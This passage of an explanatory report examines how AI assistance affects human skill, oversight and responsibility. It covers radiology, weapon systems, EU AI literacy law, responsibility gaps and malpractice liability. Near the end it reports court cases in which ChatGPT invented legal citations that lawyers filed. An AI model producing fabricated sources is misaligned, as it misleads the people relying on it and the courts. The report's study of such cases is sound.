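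*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) reports a second experiment with similar results. People solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which they could request AI help. The researchers varied the cost of a request, and people asked more often when it was lower. Those who asked for help did worse once it was no longer available, while people who put more effort into solving puzzles themselves improved more. Here too people chose whether to ask, so those who asked may have been the ones who were struggling.

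### People who never had the skill

A newcomer who works with the machine from the first day may never acquire the skills that an experienced partner can lose. Bainbridge reported the worry that automated plants depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. The colonoscopy study did not test this, because all its doctors had at least eight years of experience. Shen and Tamkin's participants were new to a software library, but not to programming. More than half had been coding for at least seven years, and only four for three years or less.

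Evidence on actual learners comes from schools. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied high-school mathematics and stated their conclusion in the title, *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. The phrase "without guardrails" leaves room for tools that help students without doing their thinking for them. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) finds a similar pattern across controlled experiments. AI often improves people's work immediately, while their later performance without it stays flat or declines, and much depends on how they use it.

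Shen and Tamkin cite a study by Wiles and colleagues of consultants without a technical background. The consultants could do data-science tasks with AI, but not once it was taken away, and Wiles and colleagues compared AI to an "exoskeleton". Such consultants can do useful work with AI, but it is hard to see how they could oversee that work, since they can't judge the analysis they produce.

An employer may not notice that a newcomer isn't learning. In call centres, consulting and several other kinds of work, the least experienced people have gained the most from AI, so their output looks fine. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* argues that existing records are much better at showing how people use the skills they already have than whether newcomers are developing any. It does not claim that current evidence proves AI is eroding learning at scale.

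Some newcomers may do well with AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a practice and contest site for programmers, from 2018 to 2025, and searched their records for a pattern suggesting that AI may be replacing practice. Ordinary users who showed the pattern more strongly tended to gain skill more slowly, but this was not so for those on the rosters of two elite contests. Among people who started in the AI era and reached the university contest, those who shifted more towards the pattern tended to perform better without AI.

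The study interprets its results to mean that AI replaces practice for some people and supplements it for others, and that contests without AI select the second group. Talent could also explain part of the difference, since nobody assigned these users a way of practising. Either way, two newcomers can produce equally good work with AI even when only one of them could check it.

### Ways of keeping the skill

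The most common proposal is regular practice without the machine. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator if that is impractical. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece, points out that pilots must regularly fly without the autopilot, and argues that employers should require similar practice from people who do knowledge work with AI. The comparison with pilots supports trying this elsewhere, but it doesn't show how much skill the practice preserves.

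The Polish centres accidentally tested whether regular practice without AI preserves doctors' skill. They switched the AI on and off by the day, so the doctors performed 648 of the 1,382 examinations in the later period (47 per cent) without it, far more practice than anyone proposes for everyday work. If AI caused the drop in detection, even this much practice did not prevent it. But the drop probably had a cause other than lost skill if this much practice should have been enough to preserve it.

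Another drawback of practising on real patients is that they go without the machine's help. A hospital can avoid this by running the software after the radiologist has read the scan alone. The patient still benefits from both, but the hospital saves little time.

One way to try to keep a skill is to do the hard part before asking the AI. A radiologist could search the slices before she asks the system anything, and a developer could work out why a program fails before she asks an agent to fix it. The results on puzzles and on Trio are consistent with this advice, but in both studies the people who thought for themselves had chosen to. Everett and colleagues randomised whether physicians answered before or after using AI, but they measured the quality of the answers, not what the physicians could later do alone. To test the advice properly, researchers would have to assign people to try first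 and then examine them weeks later without AI.

Training on a machine's known failures would teach people what to look for. Bainbridge cites research in which simple pictures were enough to teach operators to detect some kinds of plant fault, but did not prepare them for unknown faults or for choosing a response. She concluded that trainers should teach general strategies, and found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions when they are there to provide intelligence. For AI systems, training on known failures is still mainly a proposal. The physicians who had taken a 20-hour course in AI literacy still did worse when ChatGPT's advice contained planted errors, but nobody had trained them on those errors.

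Periodic testing reveals a loss of skill but does little by itself to prevent it. People have to be tested without the machine. Wu and colleagues found that predictions based on people's performance with AI overestimated how well those who had asked for help could do without it.

Routine results are a poor substitute for a test because they vary so much. A hospital would need about 825 of a doctor's examinations before the change and 825 after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in her detection rate from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The doctors in the Polish study averaged 76 examinations each across both periods. Testing doctors on a set of scans with known answers would be more efficient, especially if the set included scans that the software gets wrong. Newcomers have no earlier performance to compare with, so the hospital would need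 a fixed standard for them to pass.

### The AI literacy duty after the Omnibus

European law requires employers to address their staff's competence, but it requires less than it did until recently. Article 4 of the AI Act applies to providers and deployers (organisations that use AI systems), whether or not the system is high-risk. Its original wording, which Prighter's *AI literacy* reproduces, required them to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff.

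The Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), replaced that wording on 27 July 2026. Organisations must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" of their staff and of others who operate AI systems on their behalf. They must consider what these people already know, the context in which the system will be used and the people it will be used on. They do not have to guarantee any specific level of literacy in any individual.

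The duty is still binding. A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls it an obligation of means and says the final text rejects the purely voluntary version the Council wanted but does not go as far as the Parliament's. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) also describes the change as a relaxation. The regulation's stated reason is that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones especially. The Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply.

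An employer therefore has to make an effort but does not have to show that it worked. A hospital could probably comply by offering a course on what the software does, where it tends to fail and how to question its results. Article 4 does not require the hospital to check whether its radiologists can still read a scan without the software. Article 26 may require more of those who oversee high-risk systems once it applies, but regulators or courts may have to decide whether the required competence includes the ability to do the task alone.

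## Measuring the person's share in a joint decision

A radiologist's judgement may have almost no effect on the reports she signs, even if the hospital has trained her, lets her overrule the software and holds her accountable for every report.

Role responsibility is the set of duties a person must answer for because of her position. Causal responsibility is how much her own contribution determined the outcome. Suppose software classifies 1,000 head scans as showing blood or no blood, and a radiologist signs 1,000 matching reports without opening the scans. She has all of the role responsibility, because no report takes effect without her signature. But she has no causal responsibility for what the reports say, since anyone with the software's answers could have written them. If she had looked at the scans and overruled the software ten times, her causal responsibility would be small but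 not zero.

### From uncertainty to a share

To put a number on this, Douer and Meyer (2020), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, used entropy, which measures how uncertain a result is before one learns it. The unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a result that is certain has an entropy of 0. If a radiologist reports blood in 95 per cent of scans, a guess of "blood" is nearly always right, and the entropy is only 0.29 bits. For a yes-or-no result with a probability *p* of yes, the formula is

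*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

Let *X* be the person's choice and *Y* the machine's classification. *H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about her choice, and *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the uncertainty that remains once the machine's classification is known. Her share is the second divided by the first:

*H*(*X*|*Y*) / *H*(*X*) = (*H*(*X*,*Y*) − *H*(*Y*)) / *H*(*X*)

*H*(*X*,*Y*) is the uncertainty about both answers together. If the person always follows the machine, her answer can be predicted exactly from the machine's, and her share is 0. If her choices are statistically independent of the machine's, knowing its answer doesn't help predict hers, and her share is 1.

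Suppose the software reports blood in half the scans and the radiologist follows it 80 per cent of the time, whichever answer it gives. She then also reports blood in half the scans, so *H*(*X*) is 1 bit. Someone who has seen the software's answer can predict hers correctly 80 per cent of the time, which leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty. The right-hand form gives the same result, (1.72 − 1) / 1 = 0.72.

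| She follows the software in | Scans in which she overrules it, per 1,000 | Her share |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of cases | 500 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 200 | 0.72 |
| 95% | 50 | 0.29 |
| 99% | 10 | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Overruling the software in one scan out of five is enough to give her a share of 0.72, because even a modest number of disagreements makes her choices much harder to predict. The share is therefore different from the percentage of decisions she made herself.

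The same measure can be applied to real data. In the knee-injury study that Campagner and colleagues analysed, the radiologists' final answer differed from the machine's in 452 of 1,548 cases, or 29 per cent. If yes and no were about equally common and the radiologists overruled each equally often, their share was about 0.87. The radiologists and the machine together still did worse than the machine alone, so a person can have a large share in a decision and make it worse.

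### A weapon system with a person in charge

Douer and Meyer applied their measure to an imaginary weapon system that detects objects, classifies each as a target or not, and engages it if the operator agrees. One object in five is a target. The operator sees the machine's classification and also has her own information, for instance from a camera when the machine uses radar. She always makes the final decision.

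Sensitivity measures how well the person and the machine can each distinguish targets from other objects. It is the gap between the average reading for targets and the average reading for other objects, in standard deviations. An observer with no bias towards either answer is right 69 per cent of the time at a sensitivity of 1 and 84 per cent of the time at a sensitivity of 2. The model assumes an ideal operator who knows the machine's error rates and combines both sources of information perfectly.

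The person's share in a joint decision falls as the machine's sensitivity rises and as her own declines. Douer and Meyer put her share below 20 per cent once the machine is more than twice as sensitive as she is, and close to zero above three times. When the two are equally sensitive, her share is 40 to 60 per cent if both are good and 60 to 80 per cent if both are poor, because a poor machine gives her little reason to change her mind.

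Her share also depends on whether she and the machine's designers agree about how bad each kind of mistake is. If they do, and the machine is three times as sensitive as she is, her share is below 10 per cent. It rises to between 40 and 50 per cent if the strength of evidence she requires before engaging differs from the machine's setting by a factor of more than ten. If the machine fires more readily than she thinks it should, she has a reason to decide for herself, even though it is much better at recognising targets.

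The calculation gives the same share whether the weapon waits for the operator's approval or proceeds unless she stops it. Baum and Laux would call her role constitutive in the first case and corrective in the second, but she has the same information and makes the same choice in both. Her influence is the same only if she has enough time. An operator with two seconds to stop a launch has less influence than one whose approval the weapon must wait for, but the model has no variable for time.

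Douer and Meyer conclude that requiring a human in the loop can be misleading, because the human may contribute very little. Their example supports this, but it doesn't show that a small share is a fault. The ideal operator's share falls because she makes fewer mistakes by relying on a better machine. A designer could raise her share by making the machine worse. Giving her better information of her own would also raise it, and would improve the decisions.

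### Predicted, measured and felt shares

People are not ideal operators, so Douer and Meyer (2019) compared the model's predictions with what students did in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*. The students played quality inspectors in a factory. Each item appeared as a rectangle, and defective items tended to be longer, but their lengths overlapped with those of intact items. A classification system showed a red or a green square, and the student then accepted or rejected the item and immediately learned whether that was right. Students lost two points for accepting a defective item and one for rejecting an intact one. Each student worked through 100 items with each of two systems, and the first 50 were mainly for practice.

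In the first experiment, 60 students each worked with both a weak and a strong system. Half had rectangles that were easy to tell apart, and half had rectangles that were hard to tell apart. In the second experiment, 30 students with the hard rectangles used two equally sensitive systems. One weighted the two kinds of mistake the same way the students' points did. The other flagged items as defective so readily that it flagged 65 per cent of the intact ones.

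| Students | System | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt contribution (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Weak, second experiment | Strong | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Weak, second experiment | Strong, with many false alarms | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

The predicted and measured shares had a correlation of 0.98, and the measured shares and felt contribution had one of 0.94. Both figures compare only six averages, from three groups of 30 students. A high correlation is also compatible with large errors. Across the six rows, the measured share rises by only about 0.6 percentage points for each point in the predicted share. The model's predictions ranked the conditions well but were badly wrong for the one that matters most for oversight, in which a weak person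 works with a strong machine.

The model's formulas imply that an ideal student in that position would have overruled the system in about 2 per cent of trials. A share of 46 per cent implies that the students did so in roughly 10 per cent. Their decisions were worse as a result. Students working with the system reached a sensitivity of 2.0, or about 84 per cent correct, compared with 2.3, or about 87 per cent correct, for the system alone. Douer and Meyer attribute this to students overestimating their own ability. The clinicians who kept their wrong answers when the machine was right made a similar mistake.

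The felt contribution averages the students' answers to three questions: how far they had used the system, whether they had relied on it more than on themselves, and whether they could have done as well without it. It measures how much they thought they had contributed, not whether they felt responsible. The students also answered a separate question about whether a person aided by the system remains responsible for the classification. Weak students who had used the strong system rated this 4.3 out of 7 on average, although they rated their own contribution at only 2.5. Answers to different questions are hard to compare, but these suggest that people do not think a small contribution fully excuses them.

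How much the students felt they had contributed depended more on how good they thought the system was than on how much they had actually contributed. They could judge the system well because they received feedback after every item. A radiologist may wait months to learn that a scan contained blood, or never learn it, so she may judge her own influence less accurately.

The number of options given to the person also matters. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on human oversight, the number of actions that overseers could choose from significantly affected how morally responsible they felt, how accurate they were and how long they took. It did not significantly affect how responsible they considered the system's developer. The entropy measure also depends on the number of options. If a system narrows a decision to *k* options, at most log₂ *k* bits of uncertainty remain for the person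 to resolve. That is 2 bits for four options and zero for one, however carefully the person considers it.

### Four radiologists

A simple comparison shows a weakness in the measure. Suppose half of the scans contain blood and the software is right in 95 per cent of cases, with its errors split evenly between missed bleeds and false alarms. Suppose also that four radiologists have the final decision.

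| What the radiologist does | Agreement with the software | Her share | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs whatever the software returns | 100% | 0 | 95% |
| Overrules the software at random in one scan out of 20 | 95% | 0.29 | 90.5% |
| Reads every scan without seeing the software's answer, and is never wrong | 95% | 0.29 | 100% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 1.00 | 50% |

A person who decides by tossing a coin has the highest possible share and makes the worst decisions. A person who overrules the machine at random has the same share as one who reads every scan correctly, because the formula uses the person's choices and the machine's classifications but not what the scan actually shows.

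The perfect reader's score is more surprising, because it is below 1 even though the software had no influence on her. Her answers match the software's in 95 per cent of scans only because both depend on whether there is blood, but the formula counts that agreement as the software's contribution. If the software improves until it is right in 99 per cent of scans, her share drops to 0.08, although she works as before.

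Douer and Meyer could reply that they set out to measure her *unique* contribution, meaning what the machine's output doesn't already contain. By that standard the low score is fair, because a hospital that replaced her with the software would lose only 5 per cent of its correct reports. But the score then measures how replaceable she is. It does not measure control, since the perfect reader would stop every error the software made and the random overruler would stop one in 20. It also can't be used to assign blame, because a careful person and a careless one can have the same share.

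A low share can still serve as a warning. If the hospital knows that the software errs in 5 per cent of scans, a radiologist who caught every error and left every correct result unchanged would have a share of 0.29. With the errors balanced as in this example, a share of 0.05 would prove that she misses some, because she overrules the software less often than it errs. A share of 0.29 or more would not prove that she catches every error, since she may be overruling the software in the wrong scans. Like average accuracy, the share does not reflect how serious the errors are.

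### When there is no separate machine answer

All of these examples concern review. In the invented exchange about the Moscow patient's scan, the radiologist's hint about the fall had already helped produce the machine's output. The measure counts only what she adds to that output, so it would count the effect of her hint as the machine's contribution. It therefore leaves out much of what Tsamados and colleagues mean by positive control.

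The measure also assumes that the person and the machine behave in a statistically stable way. Learning, fatigue and frequent changes of role violate this assumption. Douer and Meyer suggest calculating the share repeatedly and checking whether it stabilizes. They also acknowledge that the human contribution is particularly hard to determine when the machine can take the initiative, since its suggestions may prompt ideas the person would not otherwise have had.

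For text from a language model, one can adapt the idea by dividing the amount of information the person's input shares with the finished text by the total information in the text. A radiologist would have a small share if she typed one line and received a full page, and a large one if she supplied a detailed draft. Unlike the original measure, this one gives her credit for steering the system. However, it would not increase her share if she checked the page line by line and rightly changed nothing.

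*Which Contributions Deserve Credit?* (He, Houde and Weisz, 2025) surveyed 155 knowledge workers about writing with an AI system. The credit they assigned varied with the type of contribution, its amount, and who had taken the initiative, so a single number for information cannot represent everything people consider when they divide credit.

### Judging one decision

An investigator examining a missed bleed wants to know about one decision. Entropy describes a distribution of decisions, so nobody can calculate it from a single event. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) therefore proposed two other measures. The first estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the person, and the second estimates how reasonable her action was.

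In one example, an alert system reports a signal and the person overrules it, but the signal was real. Signals occur in 20 per cent of cases. The probability of a signal is 72 per cent given the alert alone, 1 per cent given her observation alone, and 8 per cent when the two are ideally combined. The first measure of her share uses a standard distance between probability distributions. The combined estimate is 0.58 away from the machine's and 0.16 away from hers, so her share of the information is 0.58 / (0.58 + 0.16), or about 79 per cent.

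To judge the action, Douer and Meyer assign 10 points to a correct decision, −10 to a false alarm and −20 to a missed signal. When the probability of a signal is 8 per cent, accepting the alert has an expected value of −8.4 points and rejecting it 7.6. Rejecting it was therefore fully reasonable, although doing so would miss a signal in 8 per cent of such cases. A radiologist can decide sensibly and still have contributed most of the information behind a wrong decision.

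The example depends on figures that an investigator will rarely have. Nobody records that a radiologist's view of the slices justified a probability of 1 per cent, and she may estimate it differently once she knows the outcome. The first measure also assumes that she combined the evidence ideally, so it describes what her share should have been. The second measure has a technical flaw, because its score for the worse action depends on the unit used for the points. Dividing all the points in the example by ten would not change the decision, but it would raise the score for accepting the alert from almost 0 to 0.2.

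Another approach asks whether the outcome would have been different if the person had acted differently. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) built on earlier work by Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern that gives a person's causal responsibility as

1 / (*N* + 1)

*N* is the smallest number of changes to the situation, mainly to what others did, needed for the person's act to be decisive. Her responsibility is 1/(*N* + 1). Suppose three radiologists vote on a doubtful scan and all three wrongly vote "no blood". One of them would have to change her vote before either of the others could decide the result, so *N* is 1 and each radiologist's responsibility is 1/2. If the vote had been two to one, either radiologist in the majority could have reversed the result alone, so *N* would be 0 and each of those two would have a responsibility of 1. The scores can add up to more than 1, so they are not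 shares.

By this measure, all four radiologists in the earlier table have a responsibility of 1 for every report, because each had the final decision and a different answer from her would have changed it. That includes the one who signs whatever the software returns. The counterfactual measure counts her ability to stop a wrong report, even though she never used it, while her entropy share is 0 because she never departed from the software's answer.

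Douer and Meyer reject the counterfactual measure for designing systems because it applies to one known set of actions, whereas a designer needs an average over many uncertain future cases. This is a good reason for a designer but matters less to an investigator explaining one case. The measure is also an incomplete account of how people assign responsibility. Lagnado and colleagues found that people's judgements also depend on how important someone seemed to the outcome before anyone acted, which is closer to that person's role. *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration* examines the harder case in which a human and an AI system act one after the other, as in semi-autonomous driving.

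The counterfactual question is more revealing when a hospital asks whether a different answer from the software would have changed the radiologist's report. It would have for a radiologist who signs everything, but not for one who never sees the software's answer. A hospital can't test this on a past case, but it can build a test set in which some radiologists see a right answer and others a wrong answer for the same scan, and compare their decisions. Dratsch and colleagues came close to this in a mammography experiment with planted errors, although the right and wrong suggestions accompanied different images.

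## Who answers when a joint decision goes wrong

If a radiologist and her software both miss a bleed, the hospital may know how much her judgement affected her reports but not whether she should answer for the mistake. That depends on what she knew, what she could have done and what her position required of her. Philosophers have argued for two decades about whether anyone can fairly be held responsible for some of a machine's mistakes. Courts have to decide case by case, and if they hold nobody liable, the patient bears the loss.

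### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through a manual that specifies what the machine will do. The operator is then responsible for the consequences if the machine works as specified, and the maker is responsible if it does not.

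A machine that learns while in use upsets this arrangement because it changes the rules it acts on after leaving the factory. The operator did not choose the new rules, and the maker could not predict them. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that has adapted to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to answer for the loss.

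Another of his examples is software that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsies. In a footnote, Matthias rejects the simple solution of having a human expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He says the software was meant for places without experts, and that if every machine could have an expert, nobody would need the machine. This sets aside joint work, but hospitals do use software alongside experts, since the two together can do better than the expert alone. By his own principle, the expert closes the responsibility gap only if she has enough control. A radiologist who cannot tell that the software searched badly lacks some of the facts she needs for that control.

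Friedman's *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* distinguishes philosophers who doubt that responsibility gaps exist, those who accept them but are not very concerned, and those who find them worrying. Sceptics, such as Tigard (2020) in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, hold that the usual ways of holding designers, operators and managers to account still work when AI is involved. Peter Königs does not rule gaps out, but asks those who worry about them to explain when they arise and why they are a problem.

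The second part of his challenge is harder to answer than it looks. Matthias himself notes that when an accident is nobody's fault, society spreads the cost through taxes and insurance. If an injured patient is compensated, it is not obvious what else she has lost. One answer is that insurance pays for the injury without providing an explanation, and gives nobody in particular a reason to prevent the next injury.

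People could also agree in advance to answer for what a system does. In *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) propose "shared responsibilization" for medical systems whose workings nobody can inspect. Buddeberg argues in *Shared Responsibility for the Use of AI* that the system itself cannot take a share, because it lacks abilities that responsibility requires, such as acting for reasons. An agreement to share responsibility is fair only if people are free to refuse it, and a junior radiologist may not be. Matthias has come to stress the role of technology companies, and told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

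### Meaningful human control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018) want designers to prevent responsibility gaps. They set two conditions for a system to be under meaningful human control.

The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation. They give the example of a program that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It did well on its test photographs, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Software for detecting bleeding would fail in the same way if it had learned to recognise the scanner in the emergency department, where bleeding is common.

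The second condition, tracing, requires that an outcome be traceable to at least one designer or operator of the system who understood what it could do and their own responsibility for its effects. The outcome can trace back to an earlier decision. A drunk driver answers for a crash because he chose to drink, even if he could no longer control the car. If a manager allows 30 seconds for each head scan, a missed bleed may trace back past the radiologist to the manager's decision.

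Neither the tracking condition nor the tracing condition identifies the person who should answer. The reasons a system must track may be those of a designer or a legislator, and one well-informed person anywhere in the chain can satisfy the tracing condition. A system can therefore be under meaningful human control even when the radiologist who works with it has very little control over it.

Researchers who turned the two conditions into design requirements added a requirement that protects the person working with the system. Her responsibility should not exceed her authority over the system, and her authority should not exceed her ability to exercise it, which includes skill, information and time. If a radiologist may reject any result but has no time to look at the image slices, she lacks the ability to exercise her authority, and the hospital should either give her the time or reduce what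 she answers for.

### The moral crumple zone

People are sometimes blamed for failures they had little control over. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but blaming the nearest human when an automated system fails protects the technology's reputation.

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, newspapers blamed human error. Operators had shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, but no control-room instrument directly showed the cooling water level, and managers had ignored recurring trouble with a filter. After Air France flight 447 crashed, American news coverage focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that ice could block the speed sensors on that model and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this aircraft. US aviation rules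 make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the autopilot does.

Soon after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault but did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's automatic braking was off while Uber's system was driving.

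Elish also gives a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s, software errors in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, led technicians to give patients massive overdoses. By the time the accidents became public, almost two years after the first, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. She infers that crumple zones tend to form in the immediate aftermath of a highly publicised accident.

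Four accidents illustrate this pattern but cannot show how common it is. The operators in three of them made mistakes, and Elish accepts that the pilots of flight 447 had enough information to recover, but she objects that blame went no further. She studied public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and did not examine legal liability.

### Whether joint work makes the problem better or worse

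People have more influence over a decision when they work with a machine than when they supervise it. By the principle that responsibility should match authority and ability, it is fairer to hold a partner to account than a supervisor called in by an alarm. A responsibility gap is also less likely, because someone competent has taken part in the decision throughout.

However, that person has also contributed to every error. In the earlier example, the radiologist and the system searched the wrong half of the skull because the ambulance crew had recorded the wrong side. In ordinary review, the software would have searched the whole scan, and its result would show whether it had missed the bleed. Here it searched only where she asked. The maker can argue that the system followed her instruction, and she can argue that a well-designed system would have warned her that half the skull remained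 unsearched. Both arguments have some force, and the ambulance crew made the first mistake.

Several people in this case had some control, so the difficulty is dividing responsibility among them. The radiologist's part is the easiest to see because she typed the instruction and signed the report. Joint work therefore makes it easier to find someone who can fairly answer for the error, but harder for that person to show that others should answer too. Measuring the radiologist's share in the decision would not settle who is to blame.

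### What an injured patient has to prove

In the United States and Germany, a patient who sues for malpractice generally has to prove that the doctor owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the injury. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) explains that the standard of care used to follow customary practice closely, but courts now ask more flexibly what a competent doctor would have done in the circumstances. In the United States, a lay jury usually decides this after hearing experts hired by each side. In Germany, judges routinely appoint an independent expert, whose opinion is often decisive.

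Suppose the man with the broken arm had been treated in either country and had come to harm. He would have to show that a competent radiologist would have reported the small haemorrhage, and that a report would have spared him the harm. The AI's outline of the blood would not prove a breach, because competent radiologists miss some findings, but it could hurt the radiologist's defence because it points out the haemorrhage. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin's observation that once someone points out an abnormality and jurors can see it for themselves, it is hard to persuade them to excuse a trained radiologist for missing it.

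Doctors have traditionally borne this liability. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2020 article on the United Kingdom and Ireland, describes courts as reluctant to hold developers liable. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* adds that when nobody can explain how a system reached its result, it is hard to establish whether the doctor relied on it carelessly or the developers tested it badly. Radiologists disagree on who should answer. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41 per cent expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for a harmful AI result, and 41 per cent favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

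### How mock jurors judge a radiologist who disagreed with an AI

Most malpractice claims settle out of court, so researchers have studied blame by giving invented cases to members of the public. Michael Bernstein and colleagues presented more than 1,300 people with two cases in which a radiologist missed an abnormality and the patient's side sued. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives the results for one case, a missed brain bleed. In 2026, the team reused that case with 282 new participants to test whether the order of work mattered. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, gives the counts for that experiment.

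| What the mock jurors read about the missed bleed | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| **2025 experiment** | |
| The radiologist worked without AI | just over 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and jurors learned how often it wrongly clears a scan | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |
| **2026 experiment, in which the AI always found the bleed** | |
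| The radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result | 106 of 142 (75%) |
| She read it first without the AI and again with it | 74 of 140 (53%) |

In Xi and Shroff (2025), *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence (AI)*, the radiologist made the same mistake in every scenario, yet the share of jurors who sided against her ranged from a third to three-quarters. Jurors were more likely to side against her when the AI had caught the finding she missed. An AI that also missed it gave her little protection, as the difference from having no AI was not statistically significant.

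Reading the scan twice brought the figure back to about where it had been without AI, although this compares two separate experiments. The gap of 22 percentage points between one reading and two is large, but with so few participants the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 33. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that the gap arises because a single reading may look like passive deference to the machine. That does not fit the case well, because the radiologist overruled the machine both times. Jurors more likely took the extra reading as a sign of care.

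The jurors were hardest on a radiologist who disagreed with the AI and turned out to be wrong. This gives radiologists a reason to follow the AI even when they think it is wrong, although an overseer has to be willing to disagree. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that the consequences of disagreeing are too severe, and that patients then suffer anxiety and unnecessary follow-up. If the Moscow radiologists had accepted every flag to protect themselves, they would have reported 12 more real bleeds and 293 that did not exist.

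Telling mock jurors how often the AI errs reduced the blame on radiologists, so a hospital that measures its software's error rates also gives its radiologists evidence for their defence. But real jurors hear from experts and deliberate together, and AJMC (2026) notes that the second experiment cannot predict real verdicts. Both experiments concern missed findings, and neither tested a radiologist who followed a false alarm or who had steered the system's search herself.

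Other experiments cover treatment. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), 2,000 US adults judged a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI's advice and whose patient was then harmed. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the study in 2023 and 2024 and added German laypeople and physicians. The patient had ovarian cancer, and the AI recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a nonstandard one. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The table rearranges the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

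| | Standard dose, AI advised it | Standard dose, AI advised against it | Nonstandard dose, AI advised it | Nonstandard dose, AI advised against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,202 US laypeople | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| 248 German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 (misprinted as 60.07) | 5.31 |
| 1,358 German laypeople | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

All three groups rated the same dose as more reasonable when the AI had recommended it. US laypeople rated it 0.42 points higher, whether the dose was standard or nonstandard. Among German physicians, the difference was statistically clear only for the nonstandard dose, and among German laypeople only for the standard dose. German courts rely on medical experts, so the physicians' views matter most there, and physicians do not seem to discount an AI's advice.

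Tacconelli and colleagues also report that people judged accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice as equivalent. This claim is loose because their test allowed differences of up to half a standard deviation, or about 0.8 points for the laypeople. German laypeople rated accepting *standard* advice only 0.51 points above rejecting it, and they treat that difference as real. Every average was above the midpoint of the scale, so the ratings do not show how many people would have found the doctor liable. Every version of the story included an AI, so the study cannot show whether the AI's support protects a doctor or its opposition harms her. Bernstein's results suggest that its opposition harms her.

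### Lawyers who sign what a chatbot invented

Courts have found it easier to assign responsibility when lawyers cite cases that a chatbot made up. In US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer did his research with ChatGPT, and a colleague signed the resulting brief without checking the cases. The judge fined both lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but wrote that lawyers have a gatekeeping role. He also faulted them for standing by the invented cases after the court questioned them.

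In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal case in Alabama, a lawyer added citations from ChatGPT to a colleague's drafts without verifying them. The judge publicly reprimanded him, the colleague and the partner who led the team, removed all three from the case and referred them to the state bar. She considered fines too weak a deterrent. She did not excuse lawyers for contributing only part of the document or for trusting a colleague to have checked it.

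This strictness is fair because a lawyer can look up a citation in minutes and can always delete it, so the lawyer's responsibility matches their ability and authority. A radiologist who signs a report of "no blood" has to read the whole scan to check it, and may still miss something. Holding the signer responsible for everything would therefore be much harsher on the radiologist than on the lawyer.

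### The maker's share from December 2026

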